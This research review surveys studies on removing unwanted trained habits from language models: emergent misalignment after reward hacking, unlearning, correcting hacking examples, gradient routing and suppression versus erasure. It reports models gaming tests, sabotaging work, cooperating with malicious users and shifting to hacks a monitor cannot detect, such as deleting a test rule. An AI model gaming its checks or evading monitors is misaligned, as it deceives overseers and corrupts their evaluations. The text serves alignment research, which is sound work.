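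Some trained behavior resists later training. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI devoted 5% of a model's reinforcement learning to conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty, fairness and openness to correction (*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, 2026). They then fine-tuned both this model and one that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning to give bad medical advice.

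| Test | Fall in score, no reinforcement learning | Fall in score, beneficial traits |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Alignment questions | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Following OpenAI's Model Spec | 0.27 | 0.16 |

The harmful training worsened medical answers in both models, but it did much less damage to the second model's behavior on other subjects. Jagadeesh and colleagues warn that the comparison can't show whether the beneficial rewards caused this difference. The right baseline would be a model with the same amount of ordinary reinforcement learning, because large amounts of any reinforcement learning may make behavior harder to change. If so, an unwanted habit from the same training could be just as hard to change.

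The test of prompts did use the right baseline. When a prompt told the models to give poor medical guidance, the average score on five health tests fell by 0.119 for the beneficial-trait model and by 0.251 for the baseline. This is evidence that the beneficial-trait model resists such instructions, but prompts don't change the weights, and the fine-tuning result still lacks a control.

Fine-tuning lowered the beneficial-trait model's medical scores more than its other scores, while in the other model the harm was about as strong outside medicine as within it. In some models, corrective training on one subject might therefore fix a habit in that subject but not in others.

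### Safety training after reward hacking

Some models that learn to hack also start to misbehave in ways unrelated to the training tasks, which researchers call *emergent misalignment*. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, by Yudelson and Ivanov, summarizes a 2025 Anthropic study in which MacDiarmid and colleagues found strong effects of this kind. The researchers taught models about reward hacks through specially written documents, then trained them on real coding tasks from Anthropic's own training. The models hacked, and also sabotaged work and cooperated with malicious users.

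Three remedies worked in that study: preventing the hacking, safety training on a diverse set of situations, and *inoculation prompting*, which involves instructing the model during training to misbehave and dropping the instruction afterwards. However, a remedy for the broader misbehavior may leave the hacking in place, because a model can game tests without sabotaging anything.

Later studies found much less misbehavior to remove. According to Yudelson and Ivanov, the UK AI Security Institute repeated the experiment with open models, and the models hacked consistently, but broader misalignment appeared only in some models and runs. Yudelson and Ivanov themselves trained two open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120b, on a varied set of coding tasks with exploitable scoring, but left out the documents about hacks. Both models hacked frequently after training, yet their scores on the Anthropic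 study's six tests of misbehavior stayed near zero, except on one test that Kimi K2.5 already sometimes failed before training.

The missing documents may explain the difference, since training on them could lead a model to treat hacking as part of a bad character. Yudelson and Ivanov also acknowledge that their training may have been too weak. They found that both models became broadly misaligned after imitating bad examples, so an inability to become misaligned does not explain the difference.

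Partway through one training run, after the model had learned to hack, researchers added a prompt that forbade hacking in the strongest terms. The model briefly obeyed and its hacking rate dropped, but the rate soon rose again. The researchers had expected the prompt to increase misbehavior by teaching the model to disobey, but misbehavior scores did not change. The tasks rewarded hacks throughout, so the run tested the effect of forbidding hacking, not of removing the reward for it.

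### Making a small agent forget an environment

*Unlearning* means deliberately removing the effect of particular training experience from a trained model. *Reinforcement Unlearning* (Ye, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) presents two methods for making an agent trained in many environments forget one of them, for example because the environment's owner has withdrawn permission to use it.

In the first method, the agent wanders at random through the environment to be forgotten and collects experience there. Training then minimizes

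average of max |*Q*′(*s*, *a*)| over states to forget + average of max |*Q*′(*s*, *a*) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)| over other states,

where *Q* holds the old value estimates, *Q*′ the new ones, and each maximum is over the actions *a* in state *s*. The first term pushes every value in the forgotten environment toward zero, and the second preserves the values everywhere else.

The second method changes the environment instead. It shows the agent false outcomes of its actions, and the agent learns a policy that fits them. For example, moving right might appear to lead somewhere it does not. A separate learner chooses the changes and is rewarded for altering the agent's policy in the target environment and for keeping the agent's rewards high in other environments.

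In a grid world, the first method raised the average number of steps to the goal in the forgotten environment from 19.3 to 55.8. Performance barely changed in most other environments, although the first method affected a few more than the second did. Both methods used about a tenth of the experience needed to retrain from scratch.

Ye and colleagues say an agent has forgotten an environment when it performs badly there, which differs from the twin-run standard. They also retrained an agent from scratch without the target environment. That agent did about as well there as the original because it had learned general rules for finding goals and avoiding obstacles. The retrained agent is the natural control copy, and the unlearned agent performed far worse than it did, so the unlearning had reduced performance far too much.

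The method also removes too much to be useful for undoing the effect of a jackpot. On the slot machine, it would push the estimated values of both arms toward zero. This would remove the learner's mistaken preference for arm 2, but also its accurate estimate that arm 1 reliably pays $1.

### Correcting bad examples instead of deleting them

When engineers find the examples behind a habit, the obvious response is to delete them, as OpenAI did when it filtered creature words out of its training data. *Correct, Don't Delete* (Epifano, 2026) compared deletion with correction in supervised fine-tuning. In one experiment, Qwen2.5-14B, an open model, was fine-tuned on a mix of 605 examples of reward hacking and 605 harmless ones. Another model then scored its answers to 150 new tasks for hacking, on a scale from 0 to 100.

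Training raised the average score from 20.9 to 63.5. Deleting 151 of the hacking examples, a quarter of the total, before training left the score at about 63. Replacing those examples with honest answers to the same prompts gave a score 21 points lower than deleting them, undoing about half of the increase. This estimate comes from three runs per condition and has a 95% confidence interval of 8 to 34 points. The 21-point difference fell just short of the threshold Epifano had set in advance for a clear result.

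Epifano ran more variations on a model that imitated bad medical advice and became misaligned on other subjects. The table shows what share of the coherent answers to 56 unrelated questions a judge model rated as misaligned.

| Change to the bad examples before training | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | 28.5% |
| Delete a quarter | 26.8% |
| Delete a quarter, add correct answers to new medical questions | 23.1% |
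| Correct a quarter | 19.5% |
| Delete half | 26.3% |
| Correct half | 14.1% |

The proportion of bad advice left in the data may explain some of this. Bad advice made up half of the original data. Deleting a quarter of it lowers its share to 43%, while correcting a quarter lowers it to 37.5% and adds examples that teach the opposite. The third row suggests that good examples help even when they answer different questions. Adding careful answers about subjects such as bicycles and pets, without deleting anything, lowered the rate to 22.7%. Rewording a tenth of the bad advice without correcting it gave no clear benefit.

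In every condition, the model still learned the habit from the remaining bad examples. Deletion might work better if an engineer could find all of them, but when Epifano tried to locate them by data attribution, the method failed on held-out data. Asking a language model to identify the most harmful answers was cheaper and more accurate. For OpenAI's goblins, correction would mean rewriting the passages with ordinary metaphors instead of deleting them.

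Corrective training also works after a model has learned the bad behavior. Epifano took the models with a rate of 28.5% and trained them for another 107 steps. The rate fell to 2.4% with corrected versions of the bad answers, 2.5% with correct answers to other medical questions, and 14.9% with general chat data. An engineer therefore may not need the original examples to repair the model. However, the repaired models' medical answers still scored at least 10 points below the original model's on a 100-point scale. Epifano does not settle whether the tendency is gone or would return with further training.

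All these models learned by imitation from a fixed set of examples. The comparison could come out differently in reinforcement learning, where each episode affects later ones.

### Confining a habit to removable parts

*Gradient routing* directs unwanted learning into parts of the network that engineers can later remove. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) applied it to reward hacking in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*. They add two sets of new neurons, called the *retain adapter* and the *forget adapter*, to every layer of a language model and leave the original weights fixed. A monitor checks each rollout for signs of hacking. Training updates both adapters unless the monitor flags the rollout, in which case it updates only the forget adapter, at double strength. After training, they delete the forget adapter.

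The method also leaves flagged answers out of GRPO's baseline. Suppose a flagged hack is the only success among 16 answers. Ordinary GRPO would give each failure an advantage of −0.26. With the hack left out, the baseline and each failure's advantage are zero, so the retain adapter learns nothing from that group.

The monitor never affects the reward, which matters because penalizing the hacks it detects can teach a model to use others. Ward and colleagues showed this with Qwen3-8B on Countdown-Code, the arithmetic task from Khalifa and colleagues. The monitor in this experiment could detect only hacks that replaced the test with a trivial one. When Ward and colleagues penalized those, the model stopped using them but learned to delete a rule from the test instead, which it did undetected in about 26% of its answers.

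With gradient routing, the model used trivial tests in up to 38% of answers during training. After the researchers deleted the forget adapter, hacking of every kind fell to nearly zero, and the share of problems the model solved was about 16 percentage points higher than before training. Without routing, when training updated both adapters on every answer, the model still hacked about 22% of the time after the deletion.

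The undetected hacks may have stayed rare because the detected ones reduced their advantage. In a group of 16 with one undetected hack and no other success, that hack has an advantage of 3.87. If eight flagged hacks also succeed, its advantage falls to 1.76 by the method's formula, so training reinforces this second way of cheating less strongly. Ward and colleagues suggest two other possible mechanisms but have little direct evidence for either. In both, the forget adapter takes over what the model would otherwise learn from undetected hacks.

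One of Ward and colleagues' smaller experiments resembles the goblin case. A 135-million-parameter model answered simple questions and earned an extra reward of 0.1 for each use of "actually", "indeed" or two similar words. The monitor could not detect "indeed", and penalizing the other words produced a model that used "indeed" constantly. Across six such toy tasks, gradient routing left less hacking than any other method they tried.

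Another test used a prompt that explicitly invited hacking. The model was Qwen3-32B, trained by imitation on coding sessions, half of which contained hacks. The monitor had labeled only a fifth of those hacks. On 99 new tasks, the model trained with routing never hacked. The untrained model and a model trained only on honest sessions each hacked on about 30% of the tasks, and a model with adapters but no routing hacked on about 80%. Each figure comes from one training run, and zero hacks in 99 tasks is compatible with a true rate of up to 3%. Without the invitation, most of the models hacked too rarely for the test to distinguish between them.

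Engineers have to install the adapters before the habit forms, so the method cannot repair a finished model. It can also reduce performance. Useful skills may end up in the forget adapter and be lost when it is removed, and if the model starts hacking in every answer, it has no honest solutions to learn from. To preserve performance without the forget adapter, Ward and colleagues switch it off for part of training, using tasks that have no hacks or that penalize hacking. When they skipped this step, performance fell to almost nothing in two of the six toy tasks.

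### Suppression and erasure

A habit is *suppressed* when it disappears from a model's answers but the network keeps the knowledge needed to produce it, and *erased* when that knowledge is gone too. The distinction doesn't apply to the two-action learner, because its policy depends on a single number. Two such learners with the same probability of choosing arm 2 will respond identically to the same rewards. A neural network can produce the same answers in many ways, some of which leave a habit much easier to revive.

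Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, measured suppression and erasure separately. They trained small transformers on sequences from an artificial grammar in which each symbol could expand in several equivalent ways, much as one idea can be expressed in different words. They then fine-tuned the models on sequences that used only half of these expansions.

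The share of deleted expansions in the models' output soon fell from about 50% to near zero. But when a deleted expansion appeared in the input, the models still treated it as equivalent to the ones that remained. That ability started to fade only after many times more training, in some cases several orders of magnitude more.

Luo and colleagues trace the two speeds to different causes. The fine-tuning data consistently favors the remaining expansions, so each update pushes the output in the same direction, and *t* updates with learning rate η move a weight by about η*t*. The model's understanding of the deleted expansions erodes only through random differences between batches. These random steps partly cancel, so they move a weight by only about η√*t*.

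This account predicts that dividing the learning rate by three should make suppression take three times as long and erasure nine times as long, and the measurements followed this pattern. Pulling the weights toward their original values delayed or prevented erasure but left suppression unchanged. A repair that stays close to the original model may therefore suppress a habit without erasing it.

A second experiment measured how fast a lost behavior comes back. Luo and colleagues trained a 34-million-parameter model on English and French, then fine-tuned it on English alone. Well before step 100, it had stopped writing French. They then resumed training in both languages from several points in the English-only run. The model regained French almost immediately when it had trained on English alone for 100 steps, but after 1,000 or more steps it took much longer, nearly as long as a model that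 had only ever learned English.

The comparison with an English-only model makes the result informative. A model that already knows some language always learns French faster than an untrained network, so using an untrained network for comparison would have made this general advantage look like retained knowledge of French. Luo and colleagues saw a similar gap between suppression and erasure in two larger coding models, but only for some formatting habits. All of these models learned by imitation, so the timing may differ in reinforcement learning.

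Relying on random drift to erase an unwanted behavior could also erode other abilities that the new training does not use, because the drift is not specific to that behavior.

### A three-part test of removal

A test of removal should compare the repaired model with a control copy that never had the habit. The first comparison is how often the habit appears on ordinary prompts, which *D*(*t*) measures. The target is the control's rate, which may not be zero.

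The second part repeats the measurement in contexts the repair did not cover, which should include prompts that resemble the original training and prompts that invite the behavior. Epifano cites work by Dubiński and colleagues in which later harmless training removed misalignment on standard questions, but it could still reappear with prompts like those in the harmful training. Walther and colleagues' simulated agents behaved similarly when the maze's original lighting returned.

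The third part measures how quickly the habit returns. The experimenter rewards the habit again in both models, or trains both to imitate the same few examples of it, and counts the updates each model needs before the habit reaches a chosen frequency. If the repaired model needs far fewer updates than the other, some trace of the habit has probably survived.

This comparison is easy to get wrong when the models start at different frequencies. In the two-action calculation for a spreading exploit, a learner that starts at 0.1% takes about eight times as many steps to reach 50% as one that starts at 1%, although neither has any hidden memory. Ordinary sampling may miss this difference in starting frequency. A safer test measures the probability that each model gives to a fixed set of texts containing the habit, and compares models that start out about equal.

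Imitation is also the better way to bring the habit back, because neither model has to discover the behavior by chance. The experimenter should teach both models an unrelated new habit too. Schulz found that earlier rewards can change how fast a model learns something else, so the old habit's quick return might reflect faster learning in general.

All three parts are necessary because a suppressed behavior can pass the first two. Luo and colleagues gave their grammar model beginnings that contained many deleted expansions and let it continue. The model still used the permitted expansions almost exclusively, although its understanding of the deleted ones was intact at that stage.

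The table applies the test to the methods above. "Not shown" means that the experiments described here do not settle the point.

| Method | Ordinary frequency | Other contexts | Speed of return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearning an environment | Overshot the control | Not shown | Not shown |
| Correcting a quarter of the hacking examples | Undid half of the increase | Not shown | Not shown |
| Corrective training after bad medical advice | Fell from 28.5% to 2.4% | Not shown | Not shown |
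| Gradient routing | Near zero | Passed with an inviting prompt, in one run | Not shown |
| Short training on other data | Near zero | Mostly passed, in the artificial grammar | Failed, in the bilingual model |
| Long training on other data | Near zero | Not shown | Nearly passed, in the bilingual model |

None of these experiments tried to remove a habit that came from a rare large reward. Epifano's models and those of Luo and colleagues learned from examples. Ward and colleagues used reinforcement learning, but it rewarded the same hacks repeatedly. Ye and colleagues removed a whole environment.

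To test a repair, an experimenter could train two copies of a model in the same way, except that only one receives a jackpot (a rare high-reward episode). The experimenter should then apply the repair to both copies, since extra training can change a behavior whether or not a jackpot came before it. If the two copies then behave alike in every context and relearn the behavior equally fast, the repair has removed the jackpot's lasting effect.

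Gradient routing could be adapted to rare high-reward episodes by having the monitor flag rollouts with unusually large rewards instead of suspicious content. A separate "forget" adapter would then collect much of what the model learned from those rollouts, and switching it off would give a rough estimate of their effect. But the monitor would flag breakthroughs as well as flukes, so deleting the adapter could remove the most useful behavior the model had learned.
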